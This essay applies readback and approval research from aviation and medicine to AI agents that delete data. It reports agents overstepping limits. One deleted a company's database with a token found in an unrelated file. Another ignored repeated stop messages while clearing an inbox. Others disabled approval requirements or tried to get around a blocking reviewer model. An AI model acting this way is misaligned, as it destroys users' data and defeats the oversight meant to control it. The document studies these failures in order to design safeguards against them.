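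In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model to ask questions on behalf of customer-service agents. They rewarded the model when the answers to its questions revealed the user's goal. Using this model improved task success by 3.7% across five agents and added only 0.3 steps per task.

In one comparison, an untrained version asked 4.2 questions per task without improving the success rate, while the trained version asked 1.3 and raised the success rate from 15.4% to 17.8%. When training instead rewarded questions that a language model rated highly, the success rate fell to 13.2%, so questions that look good evidently do not always help.

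Deng and colleagues' model considers whether to ask a question only after a tool call has run and returned its result. This works for a failed search but is too late for a deletion. For irreversible actions, the harness would have to hold the call while the model decides whether to ask.

### Looking before asking

An agent that keeps asking for clarification becomes unusable. Even the model that Li and colleagues trained would be tiresome. In their financial data, about 16% of requests were ambiguous. Out of 100 requests, the model would ask for clarification on about 14 of the 16 ambiguous ones and 22 of the 84 clear ones, so most of its questions would be unnecessary.

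Needless questions also lower d, because operators stop reading them. If d fell from 1 to 0.5 for the backup in the first table, the expected cost of asking would rise from one dollar to 251. An agent should therefore ask only when the answer matters and it cannot find the answer itself.

When an instruction is ambiguous, it is best for the agent to look up the missing information before asking the operator. A read-only lookup takes a moment, changes nothing and often removes the ambiguity. For example, if the agent lists the backups on server fifteen and finds only one, it doesn't need to ask which one the operator means.

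*CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and Andre, 2026) tests this skill in a simulated in-car assistant. The project page lists 250 tasks, 58 tools and 19 rules that the assistant must follow. In the ambiguous tasks, the assistant should ask the driver only when it can't find the answer itself. Even the best reasoning models tested passed fewer than half of these tasks consistently, because they acted too early.

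In one example from *TRACE* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a driver asked for the headlights because it was dark. GPT-5.5 switched on the low beams at once and reported that they were on. With written guidance on how to use the car's tools, the same model first checked the lights and found the low beams already on. It concluded that the driver probably wanted the high beams, and asked before switching them on.

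The guidance raised the share of ambiguous tasks that GPT-5.5 passed in all three attempts from 39.3% to 94.6%, but Wu and colleagues had refined the guidance on those same tasks. A better estimate of the benefit comes from 30 hidden tasks of all kinds, on which the guidance raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 50% to 70%. It also made each attempt use 72% more text and raised the median time per task from 21 to 26 seconds. A five-second delay would be irritating when turning on headlights, but it hardly matters when deleting a backup.

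A lookup helps only if the agent acts on what it finds. In the AgentAbstain tasks where the reason to stop appeared during the work, 74% of failures came after the agent had seen that reason in a tool's result. The harness should therefore enforce the simplest cases itself. For example, if a complete list shows two backups that fit the description, the harness should block the deletion until the operator chooses one. The agent should also look up only the data it needs, since searching too widely can expose private information.

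Sometimes the operator still won't answer the agent's question, or will give an answer, such as "the old one", that fits both files. The agent should then decline and tell the operator that it has deleted nothing, after confirming this in the server's log. If it stops silently, the operator won't know whether the backup still exists, and may repeat the command or assume that it worked.

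## Reading the command back

An agent asks a clarification question only when it notices that something is unclear. If it mishears "server fifteen" as "server fifty", it won't ask, because "server fifty" is just as clear. A readback can catch this error because the receiver repeats every command, including the ones that seem obvious, and the sender listens for a difference.

### The procedure and its rules

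After the sender gives a command, the receiver repeats it in a readback. The sender then compares the readback with the command, a step called the hearback, and confirms or corrects it. After a correction, the receiver reads the command back again. Hospitals call this closed-loop communication. A hearback error occurs when the sender doesn't correct a wrong readback.

Industries differ in which of these steps they require. In American air traffic control (ATC), the pilots' manual suggests reading back the numbers in altitudes and headings, and the controllers' handbook instructs controllers to verify each readback, according to Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix (2009), in *The Outcome of ATC Message Length and Complexity*. Controllers usually say nothing if the readback is correct, so a pilot who hears nothing can't tell whether the controller checked the readback or was busy with something else.

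COM-002-4, the North American standard for spoken orders on the electric grid, requires the person who receives an order to repeat it, though not necessarily word for word, and get the issuer's confirmation. If the issuer hears no reply, or thinks the receiver has not understood, the issuer has to take some other action.

American hospitals commonly have the person who receives a telephoned order or critical test result write it down and then read back what is on the page. This checks both what the receiver heard and the record that other staff will use. American doctrine has a similar rule for close air support, in which aircraft attack targets near friendly troops. The aircrew reads back the target's elevation, its location and any restrictions on the attack. If the weapon will steer itself to coordinates, the crew reads them from the aircraft's or the weapon's own system instead of from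 handwritten notes.

The command is read back from the system because people can repeat a number correctly and then enter a different one. *An Analysis of TRACON (Terminal Radar Approach Control) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, Brett and Han, 1996), a study of approach control near busy airports, describes a pilot who read back the right radio frequency and dialled in the wrong one. The controller could not have caught the error by listening. It was discovered only because the pilot called back to ask for the frequency again.

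### Errors on air traffic control tapes

The most detailed counts of readback errors come from recordings of American air traffic control. Cardosi's 1993 study, which also counted call-sign mix-ups, used 47 hours of tape from eight centres that guide aircraft between airports. Three pilots and a former controller transcribed every error. Of 3,576 instructions, such as a new altitude or radio frequency, pilots repeated 71% in full and 12% in part. They made 27 readback errors, and controllers missed three of them.

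In one of the three, a controller told a crew to descend to 12,000 feet and the pilot read back "two thousand". The controller then gave the local altimeter setting without mentioning the altitude. In another, the pilot read back a speed of 200 knots as 300 and also got the altimeter setting wrong. The controller corrected the altimeter setting, which came last in the readback, but missed the speed.

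In one of the 386 incident reports that Cardosi and colleagues analysed, a crew read back two wrong altitudes in one message, and the controllers caught only one. A person who has just found one error may stop looking for others. After any correction, the receiver should therefore repeat the whole command, including the parts that seemed right.

Fewer than 1% of readbacks are wrong, but there are so many messages that this comes to nearly one wrong readback an hour on each frequency. Because errors are rare, controllers come to expect a correct readback, which makes the wrong ones harder to catch. Controllers are also often planning their next message while the pilot is still speaking.

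*An Analysis of Tower (Local) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1994) applied the same method to ten airport towers. Pilots made 19 readback errors in response to 8,444 messages, and controllers missed seven of them. But pilots answered 27% of the messages with a bare acknowledgement such as "roger" and another 7% with only a click of the microphone. These replies cannot contain a readback error and give the controller nothing to check, so the low error count may partly reflect a lack of readbacks.

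A quarter of the errors in the incident reports involved a missing readback. In one case, a first officer asked to fly directly to a navigation point. The controller replied "unable", but the captain heard "when able, direct". The first officer answered with only the flight number, which fitted both versions. For the same reason, an agent that answers "Understood" or "On it" gives the operator no way to find a mistake.

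### Why estimates of missed errors run from 11% to 92%

Figures for how often people miss a wrong readback range from 11% to 92%. The table shows where the main figures come from.

| Recordings | What counted as an error | Errors | Not corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between airports, 1993 report | Wrong information | 27 | 3 (11%) |
| Airport towers, 1994 report | Wrong information | 19 | 7 (37%) |
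| Approach control, 1996 report | Wrong information | 81 | 32 (40%) |
| Approach control, 1993 article | Wrong information | Under 1% of messages | About half |
| Approach control, 2006 report | Wrong or missing information | 723 | 665 (92%) |
| The same 2006 recordings | Wrong numbers only | 128 | 90 (70%) |

The 11% rests on three missed errors. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 29%. The tower figure is just as uncertain, and could plausibly be anywhere from about 16% to 62%. It also excludes one case in which a pilot, told to cross runway 29 Left, read back 29 Right and the controller said nothing. Cardosi judged the reply to be a slip of the tongue because the pilot had just landed on 29 Right. Including it would have raised the share of missed errors from 37% to 40%.

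The first three studies used nearly the same method, so it is reasonable to combine their results. Across the three, controllers missed 42 of 127 wrong readbacks, or about a third. The estimate of "about half" comes from a study of approach control, *Analysis of Problems in Routine Controller-Pilot Communication* (Morrow, Lee and Rodvold, 1993). According to Cardosi, the study used 42 hours of recordings, and controllers corrected only half the errors.

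The measured rate of readback errors depends on how strictly they are scored. Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix (2006), in *The Outcome of ATC Message Complexity on Pilot Readback Performance*, analysed 50 hours of tape from five of the busiest approach control facilities in the United States. They counted an error whenever a pilot left out a required word or digit, so answering an instruction to fly at 180 knots with "eighty on the speed" was an error. By this standard, about 6% of readbacks were faulty, compared with about 1% in an earlier study of approach control. When they scored the same tapes more leniently, the figure fell to 1.3%.

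Omissions made up 64% of the 723 errors, and controllers corrected fewer than 2% of them. Many of the controllers who said nothing probably heard the omission and decided that it did not matter. For example, no airliner flies an approach at 80 knots, so "eighty on the speed" almost certainly meant 180. The tapes record only whether a controller spoke up, so they can't show how many noticed an omission and let it pass.

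In a later study by Prinzo and colleagues, which covered 51 hours of traffic between airports, 71% of readbacks were faulty, but that figure depends heavily on what counts as a fault. In 67% of all readbacks, the only fault was an omission, nearly always of a word such as "point" in a radio frequency. Pilots changed or swapped information in 4% of readbacks.

The definition does not explain everything. In the 2006 study, pilots read back 128 wrong numbers, which would count as errors under any definition, and controllers corrected only 38. They let 70% pass, compared with 40% of the errors in the earlier approach study, a difference too large to be due to chance. Traffic may be one reason, since all the later tapes came from busy periods and only half of the earlier ones did. Controllers may also have saved their corrections for errors that could cause harm. They could wait and see on radar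 whether the aircraft did the right thing.

For a command channel, the relevant range is therefore roughly one third to two thirds, because the 11% is too uncertain to rely on and the 92% comes mostly from missing words that everyone understood. But the controllers in all these studies were trained to listen for errors, and many could see the aircraft on a screen afterwards. The operator of server fifteen may have had no such training, and a deletion happens too fast for anyone to catch a mistake by watching.

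Omissions also matter more for a server than for an aircraft. A pilot can safely read back "eighty on the speed" because only one speed fits. If an agent says "deleting the November backup" and there are two from November, the readback omits the day, which is the detail that most needs checking.

### Which errors people catch

In the 1996 approach study, controllers missed 21% of wrong altitudes and 24% of wrong frequencies, but 55% of wrong headings. Cardosi and colleagues suggest that controllers assign the same few altitudes and frequencies all day, so an unusual one stands out. A heading can be almost any number up to 360, so few sound odd.

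The 2006 tapes show the same pattern, though the numbers are small. Controllers corrected 17 of 42 wrong digits in frequencies but only 6 of 32 in headings.

A wrong backup date, like a wrong aircraft heading, can be hard to notice. If a server makes a backup every night, every date in the past month is plausible, so an operator who hears "11 November" instead of "1 November" has little reason to pause. An operator who works mainly on "Harbour" will probably notice if the readback says "Copper", as a pilot might with an unfamiliar radio frequency. When a wrong value would not stand out, the readback can add a fact that would, such as "the newest backup on this server".

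### Longer messages

Cardosi counted the pieces of new information in each message. "Fly heading 090" has one, and "turn left heading 090" has two, because the pilot could also get the direction wrong. Pilots made readback errors on 0.4% of messages with one piece of information, 0.7% with three and 1.4% with four. Messages with five or more pieces made up about 4% of the total but 26% of the errors. In the approach study, messages with four or more pieces made up 26% of readbacks and 51% of the errors.

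The towers were an exception, as length made little difference there and pilots made no errors reading back messages with nine or more pieces of information. Cardosi's explanation is that pilots near an airport can often predict a long message because they know the usual procedure and have heard what the controller told other crews. They may also have a pen ready.

Much of the problem comes from numbers in the same message interfering with one another. One controller told a pilot to fly heading 310 and slow to 210 knots. The pilot read back "three ten on the speed, two ten on the heading", swapping two numbers that both ended in "ten", and the controller missed the error. A controller's correction can have a similar effect. One controller began a heading with "one", stopped, said "correction", and gave the right heading of 180, followed by an altitude of 12,000 feet. The pilot combined the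 two numbers and read back a heading of 120.

Tapes alone cannot prove that length causes errors, because controllers may send long messages at the busiest moments. Experiments provide stronger evidence. Flight Safety Foundation (1998) describes a laboratory study by Judith Bürki-Cohen in which airline pilots, each with at least 3,000 hours of flight time, listened to recorded instructions over headsets and read them back. The more information an instruction contained, the more likely a pilot was to get it wrong, leave something out or ask for a repeat. In a flight simulation that Cardosi and colleagues cite, pilots made more errors after one message with four commands than after two messages with two commands each.

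In another laboratory comparison, the same controller read the same complex instructions at 156 and at 210 words a minute. Errors and requests for repeats rose from 5% at the slower speed to 12% at the faster one. A voice agent that rushes the readback to save time may lose part of its benefit.

Prinzo and colleagues found a much steeper rise in faulty readbacks with message length in 2006. Pilots gave a faulty readback to 3.8% of messages about one topic, such as altitude or speed, and to 25.7% of messages about four topics. But longer messages also contain more words to leave out, so the study's strict scoring exaggerates the effect. The increase was clear only during the approach to an airport, when pilots are busy. In the later study of traffic between airports, pilots gave more wrong information and omitted more when messages covered more topics.

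Cardosi recommends no more than four pieces of information in an unexpected message, and Prinzo and colleagues no more than three topics, though neither figure is a sharp limit. For server commands, the more useful rule is to read back one irreversible action at a time. If the operator says, "Delete the old backup on server fifteen, move the one from server sixteen, and keep everything for 30 days from now on," and the agent repeats all of this in one sentence, the operator can easily miss that it has swapped fifteen and sixteen. With a screen, the operator has less to remember but still has to read each line.

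### Evidence from hospitals

A readback takes time, but there is some evidence from medicine that it catches errors. In *Improving Patient Safety by Repeating (Read-Back) Telephone Reports of Critical Information*, Barenfanger and colleagues (2004) examined 822 telephone calls in which laboratory staff asked the person receiving a report to repeat it. They found errors in 29 calls (3.5%), and the staff could then correct them. The true rate may have been higher, because the count includes only errors the caller noticed.

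This is several times the rate on the early air traffic tapes. The settings are too different for a direct comparison, but people who rarely use a fixed phraseology may well make more mistakes. An operator talking to an agent in ordinary language is more like the nurse than the pilot.

Researchers studying trauma teams have mostly asked a different question, whether closed-loop communication helps teams complete tasks. El-Shafy and colleagues (2018), in *Closed-Loop Communication Improves Task Completion in Pediatric Trauma Resuscitation*, reviewed videos of 89 emergencies involving injured children. The teams closed the loop on about a quarter of the 387 spoken orders, and staff completed those orders 3.6 times sooner than the others.

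That result counters the complaint that repeating orders wastes time in an emergency. One likely reason is that nobody may take responsibility for an order called out to a whole room until somebody repeats it. But El-Shafy and colleagues did not assign which orders would be repeated, and staff may have been more likely to repeat orders they were about to carry out anyway. The study also measured speed, not whether staff carried out the right order, so it is weaker evidence that closed-loop communication prevents wrong actions than that it helps people act.

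### Software that checks the readback

Because people miss so many wrong readbacks, researchers have tried to build software that catches them. The software transcribes both the instruction and the reply, extracts the values from each, and raises an alarm if they differ. HAAWAII, a European research project on air traffic control, detected about 80% of readback errors this way, with a false alarm rate of 11%.

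Whether those figures are good enough depends on how often pilots read instructions back incorrectly. Suppose that 1% of readbacks are wrong and that the 11% is a share of the correct ones. Out of 1,000 readbacks, the software would catch eight of the ten errors and raise 109 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 15 would be genuine. Controllers at Haneda had already learned to distrust a runway warning that was often wrong, and they could well come to distrust these alarms too.

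*SCOPE*, the May 2026 paper that cites the Haneda collision, tested its readback checker on semi-synthetic (partly artificial) data. This is a practical way to start, because genuine errors are so rare that collecting thousands of them would take years. But the test does not show how the software would handle the odd mixtures of numbers, slang and half-finished sentences on real tapes. In the study of traffic between airports, for example, pilots told to use a frequency ending in "one niner point zero" sometimes answered "nineteen zip".

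Readbacks are easier to check in an agent's harness because the restatement and the tool call are both text. Ordinary software can compare the file names in the two and block the call if they differ. This requires no speech recognition and should almost never raise a false alarm. But it only catches differences between the agent's stated plan and its action. If the agent has misunderstood the operator, the same wrong file name will appear in both texts, and the software won't block the call.

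### What a correct readback can hide

A readback compares what the receiver heard with what the sender remembers saying. Several serious errors leave no difference between the two.

The sender may have given the wrong command. One controller in the incident reports gave a pilot an initial heading of 200 degrees when the right one was 050. The pilot read the instruction back correctly, and the controller didn't notice the mistake. Cardosi and colleagues found 73 reports of this general kind, about 18% of the errors they classified. These figures come from voluntary reports, so they don't show how often controllers catch their own mistakes during readback. A readback lets the sender hear the command again, but a sender who believes it was right may find it hard to notice the error.

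In Europe, the same kind of error accounted for 5% of 444 communication incidents from 2002 and 2003, according to *Air-ground Communication Safety Study* (van Es, 2004). Much of the gap again comes from differences in definition. Van Es included equipment faults and lost contact, which together made up 38% of the incidents, while Cardosi and colleagues looked only at human errors.

Sender and receiver may also share a false belief. If the operator and the agent both wrongly think that server fifteen's old backup has a copy elsewhere, a perfect readback of "delete the old backup" will not reveal the mistake. At Haneda, the pilots repeated their instruction correctly but later entered the runway because the captain had come to believe that he had permission.

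A pilot can repeat a command correctly and still misunderstand it. A controller told one aircraft to turn to a heading of 270, and the pilot answered "Roger 270". The controller then told a second aircraft to turn to the same heading, and its pilot replied, "OK, leaving 310 for 270." The controller took this to mean a turn from a heading of 310 to one of 270. The pilot meant a descent from 31,000 to 27,000 feet, and the aircraft descended too close to other traffic. The pilot had repeated the right number and added a second that could have revealed the mistake, but didn't say whether they were headings or altitudes.

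Commands to a server can contain numbers without units too. On a server that makes one backup a week, an operator might say "keep seven", meaning the last seven backups, and the agent might interpret it as seven days. The readback "keeping seven" would not reveal the mistake, and the server would delete six backups the operator wanted.

The sender can also mishear the readback. Van Es reprints an Australian case in which a controller in Darwin told colleagues in Brisbane that a Boeing 737 would cruise at level 350, or about 35,000 feet. The Brisbane controllers misheard this as 390 and read back "three niner zero". The signal faded just as they said "niner", and the Darwin controller heard "five". Another 737 was flying the opposite way on the same route at 350. Near Mount Isa, one crew became aware of the other aircraft, and the crews were left to avoid each other.

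Here both sides followed the procedure, but it failed because the command and the readback used the same poor line. An operator who gives a command through a noisy headset should therefore get the readback on a screen where possible. The pilots who tested voice control on the BAC 1-11 had another reason to prefer a screen, since they already had too much to listen to.

### What an agent should repeat

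When the operator says, "Delete the old backup on server fifteen," the agent could reply with anything from a bare acknowledgement to a full description of what it is about to do. The table shows which mistakes the operator could notice from each reply.

| The agent's reply | Wrong server | Wrong backup | No other copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Understood" | No | No | No |
| "I'll delete the old backup on server fifteen" | Yes | No | No |
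| "Delete the backup of 1 November on server one five" | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Delete the backup of 1 November on server one five. No other copy exists" | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The second reply is a readback as pilots use the term. It repeats the words of the command but doesn't show which file the agent has chosen, so the agent should name that file.

The last reply can also help catch errors that an ordinary readback can miss. If the operator named the wrong server, hearing "fifteen" again may not reveal the mistake, but an unexpected date might. If both sides had assumed that a copy existed, the final sentence corrects that assumption. This works only if the agent has looked up the facts. If it only infers whether another copy exists, it adds another unchecked belief to the exchange.

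The harness should write the restatement from the tool call and the server's own records. If the model writes a summary separately from the tool call, the summary may name one file and the call another, just as a pilot may repeat one frequency and dial a different one. Restating the tool call itself is like reading back the coordinates entered in a weapon's system. Once the operator confirms, the harness should run exactly that call. If anything in it changes, even the order of two deletions, the operator needs a new restatement.

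A readback should label each number. In "Keep backups for seven days; this deletes six files", both the word "days" and the file count would have exposed the misunderstanding over "keep seven". The file count is especially useful because the operator never mentioned it, so the system can't have copied it from the command.

The restatement should cover only the action, the target, any limit and what will be permanently lost. Those four items are about as many as Cardosi recommends for an unexpected message. The file's full path, its checksum and the name of the tool may help someone who investigates later, but they belong in the log or behind a button. Twenty deletions are too many to read aloud, so the harness should list them on a screen, starting with any files that have no other copy.

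A correction can change more than the word the operator corrects. Suppose the agent says "server one five, backup of 1 November" and the operator replies, "No, sixteen." The old backup on server sixteen may date from 12 October and have no copy. If the agent answers only "Changed to sixteen," it leaves out both facts. It needs to search again and restate the whole command.

The agent should then wait for an explicit answer, as the grid standard requires. It can leave a backup where it is for another minute, whereas an aircraft keeps flying while the controller considers a readback.

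Even a well-written restatement works only if someone compares it with what they wanted. In most of the tape studies, trained controllers let at least a third of wrong readbacks pass, even though they knew that a missed error could put two aircraft on the same course. Operators who have seen hundreds of correct restatements will expect the next one to be correct. Designers should plant wrong restatements in a test system and measure how many the operators catch, rather than assume that an operator will notice a wrong date because the screen displays it.

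## Asking for approval and leaving time to stop

A readback tests whether the machine has understood a command, while an approval prompt asks a person to allow or refuse an action just before it runs. One message can do both, but a correctly understood command can still lead to an action the operator would refuse. For example, an agent may correctly read back "Free up some space on server fifteen" and then decide to delete the old backup, which the operator never mentioned. The operator gets a chance to refuse the deletion only if a prompt asks about it.

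### What a 93% approval rate means

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked users for approval by default before it ran commands or changed files. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts. In August 2026, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%.

An approval rate of 97% doesn't show how many dangerous actions users miss, because it counts every prompt, and most prompts are probably about harmless actions that a careful person would also approve. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 prompts are dangerous. A user who refuses 30 prompts has an approval rate of 97%, whether those 30 include all of the dangerous ones or none of them. To measure how often users miss dangerous actions, someone has to identify the dangerous prompts and count approvals among only those.

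Other figures from the same article show more clearly that many users did not want to be asked. About 62% had either switched the prompts off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off.

Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual actions. A plan may be easier to judge because it shows what the steps are for. But people also reject plans because they prefer another approach, so the 39% does not measure how often users caught a dangerous plan.

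### Habituation, and a test with planted commands

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that keeps happening without consequence. After fifty harmless approval prompts, a user has learned that reading the next one will probably change nothing, and may press "yes" out of habit.

Anthropic tested how well people review approval prompts by hiring 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. They refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

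The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real operator. But they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing the prompts. It does not say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If hasty testers reached 50 prompts sooner, part of the fall from 17% to 5% reflects differences between testers rather than repetition.

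Testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session, so habituation cannot be the whole problem. Many people may not read prompts carefully from the start, or may not understand what a shell command will do.

### Letting software answer most of the prompts

Anthropic's replacement, auto mode, uses a second language model to review the agent's actions. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision. If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer alternative or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user about each action.

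This reviewer blocked 937 of the 1,053 planted commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands it missed, so using both checks would have raised the total to just 89.6%. They caught about 15% of the commands that the reviewer blocked, but only about 5% of those it missed. The two checks therefore tended to miss the same commands, and a designer who assumed that their errors were independent would overestimate how many commands the pair would catch.

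An earlier version of the reviewer did less well on real mistakes, missing 17% of the 52 actions Anthropic collected in which its agents had gone beyond what employees wanted. It blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. A request to clean up a proposed code change, for example, doesn't give permission to overwrite the project's history.

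Anthropic also looked at real sessions flagged by its safety systems. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This advice makes sense only if they review more carefully than the testers did, which is more likely when approval prompts are rare and the data is their own.

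Which actions need approval matters more than how many approval requests there are. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded runs of an older agent and counted the points at which different rules would have required approval. They used 1,209 ordinary runs and 29 runs in which planted text had led the agent to do something harmful.

| When the harness asks | Prompts in ordinary runs | Harmful actions that trigger a prompt |
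|---|---|---|
| Before the most severe actions only | 1,087 | 9 of 29 |
| Before anything that changes data | 1,895 | 18 of 29 |
| Also before an action that could send out data the agent has read | 1,904 | 29 of 29 |

The last rule covered 11 more harmful actions but required nine extra prompts. It covered all 11 only because it treated visiting a web page as a way to send data out. The page's address can contain private text. The replay does not show whether a person would have refused any of these actions.

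### What each kind of approval makes a person notice

A yes/no prompt lets a person approve an action without reading it. Other designs require more attention, though each can still fail.

| Check | What the person has to do | How it can still fail |
|---|---|---|
| A "yes" or "no" button | Find the button | The person doesn't read the prompt |
| Typing the object's name | Produce the right name | The person copies it from the screen |
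| Approval by a second person | Get someone else to look | The second person trusts the first, or shares the same false belief |
| Approval on a separate device | Leave the conversation and look at another display | The person gets into the habit of tapping "yes" there too |

Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, called for some of these checks after an agent deleted his company's database. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, he argues that destructive operations need a confirmation that an agent cannot complete alone, such as typing the name of the storage volume or approving the deletion by text message or email. He had not tested these designs, and the table above also rests on reasoning, not measured rates of caught errors.

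An agent can fill in a text field as easily as a person can, so the server has to collect the typed name through a page or device that the agent cannot use. The person also has to be able to recognize what the name refers to. The deleted volume's identifier began with "3d2c42fb", and someone copying it would not have learned that the volume held live customer data.

For the backup on server fifteen, the operator should enter the date of the backup to delete before the screen shows which file the agent has chosen. The server can then compare that date with the agent's choice. If the screen shows "1 November" first, the operator may just copy it, and a match would not show that the operator meant to delete that file.

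A second person helps most when they know something the first does not, like the officers in Hawaii who knew the attack was a drill. A second approver should therefore see the original request and the exact planned action, not just a message that a colleague wants approval.

### A spoken confirmation in Portland

In the 2018 Amazon Echo case, the device accepted background talk even as the spoken confirmation. The family in Portland learned that their speaker had recorded them when an employee of the husband contacted them. He had received an audio file of them discussing hardwood floors and thought someone had hacked their device, according to CBS News' *Amazon*.

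The speaker's last question was well designed because it named the person who would receive the message, so anyone listening could have noticed the mistake. But the speaker took its answer from the same conversation that had produced the false command.

Amazon called the string of events unlikely, but the four steps (the wake word, the request, the contact's name and the final "right") were not independent. If they had been, and background talk had a one in 100 chance of passing each step, it would pass all four once in 100 million times. Instead, the first mistake made the speaker treat the rest of the conversation as meant for it, and each question it asked gave background talk another chance to pass as an answer. Requiring a tap on a phone would have stopped the sequence, because background talk can't produce a tap.

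### How OpenAI and Anthropic test for confirmation

Recent system cards, the reports developers publish on a new model's abilities, risks and safeguards, include tests of whether agents ask before consequential acts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in simulated workplace software, including email and sales tools. The tasks have ambiguous instructions and objects that are easy to confuse, but each can be finished safely. OpenAI ran them with and without a confirmation policy, meaning written instructions that tell the model when it must stop and get the user's approval.

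| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised message to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Private data sent out | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

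The policy helped the older model much more than the newer one, which already avoided most of these outcomes without it. The zeros are encouraging, but OpenAI does not give the number of runs, so a low rate of destructive actions is still possible. The tests also don't measure how users respond to the model's questions. A model that asked before every step could do very well on the tests, even though its users would soon stop reading the questions.

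The card also reports cases in which approval failed because of what the agent did. In a simulation based on OpenAI's internal coding work, a user asked Astra to set up an hourly helper that would fix failing tests and merge the results. Astra gave the helper every available permission and turned off the requirement that individual actions be approved.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra on simulated hacking exercises in which it could attack systems outside the exercise. Astra often asked for permission first (81%), but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). In some of those cases, its reasoning showed it had recognised the messages as automated. This is another reason for the harness, not the agent, to record whether a person has approved an action.

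OpenAI also tested what its models do when a second model blocks an action. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning effort, and Astra never did. In a test of always-on agents built on Astra, OpenAI changed the task or the agent's permissions partway through. The agents responded properly in 45 of 49 runs, including all 17 in which OpenAI explicitly changed the permissions.

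They did worse when they had to infer the limits of each task in a long series. A moderate overstep occurred in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten. An approval should therefore expire when the task it was given for ends.

Anthropic tests for destructive behaviour in a purpose-built simulation and by having a model continue from points in recorded Claude Code sessions. Its June 2026 card for Mythos 5 reports that the model still took destructive actions at times, and that its internal activity indicated it was aware of crossing a line as it did so. If that is right, reminding the model that destructive actions are wrong may not tell it anything new, and the server has to enforce the limit.

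### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was working in PocketOS's test environment. According to Crane, it ran into a problem with a login credential and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It searched for an access token, which works like a password for software, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane's company had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed the deletion of live data.

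The agent then sent a single request to Railway, which hosted the database, and erased the database and its backups in nine seconds. The agent had been given written instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them, but nothing in Railway's systems enforced those instructions. The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars from businesses that no longer had their bookings. Crane's staff restored a three-month-old copy and began rebuilding the rest from payment records, calendars and emails.

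Crane published his account before he knew whether Railway could recover the data. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Railway did recover it, and that PocketOS had it back by 30 April. In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the company keeps separate disaster copies at another site, and that the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable.

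The deletion was therefore reversible, but not by PocketOS. For more than a day, Crane could not find out whether anyone could reverse it, and his customers had to work as if the data were lost. A copy that only the hosting company can restore is much better than none, but a designer should also ask how long restoration takes and who must approve it.

Railway already protected against this mistake on its website, where users had 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume. The agent used the programming interface, where deletion took effect immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay there too. A delay has to be enforced where the data is stored, so that it applies to every way of deleting that data.

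### Stop messages that did not stop the agent

In February 2026, Summer Yue's agent lost her instruction to wait for approval and began clearing her inbox. She noticed while it was still running but could not stop it from her phone. Willison (2026) reproduces her account and describes her screenshot of the conversation. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 to stop and do nothing, and at 6:03 she wrote "STOP OPENCLAW", using the name of the agent software. The agent kept running commands, including one with a note to keep looping until everything old was gone.

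Yue wrote that she had to run to her computer "like I was defusing a bomb". The agent stopped only when she killed all its processes on that machine, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. Reports of the damage differ. Goldman (2026) writes in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the agent's own message said it had trashed or archived hundreds of emails.

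These accounts don't establish whether the model read the stop messages and carried on, or whether the software held them back until the current job was finished. Either way, a stop signal should work even if the model doesn't understand or receive it. The signal should go to the harness, which checks for it before every tool call, and to the server, which cancels the agent's access. It should also stop any helpers or scheduled jobs that the agent has started.

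Yue's messages also give a rough idea of how long a person takes to react. About a minute passed between her asking what was happening and her telling the agent not to do it. The agent that deleted roughly 48,000 files in 103 seconds removed about 466 a second. At that rate it could delete about 28,000 files in a minute, and even a person who hit the stop button within one second would lose hundreds.

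At PocketOS, a stop button would have been useless once the agent had sent its request, because that one request deleted everything. Stopping works for long jobs made of many small steps. The harness can make stopping more effective by deleting files one at a time and pausing after the first few so a person can check the result.

### Delays, rehearsals and copies

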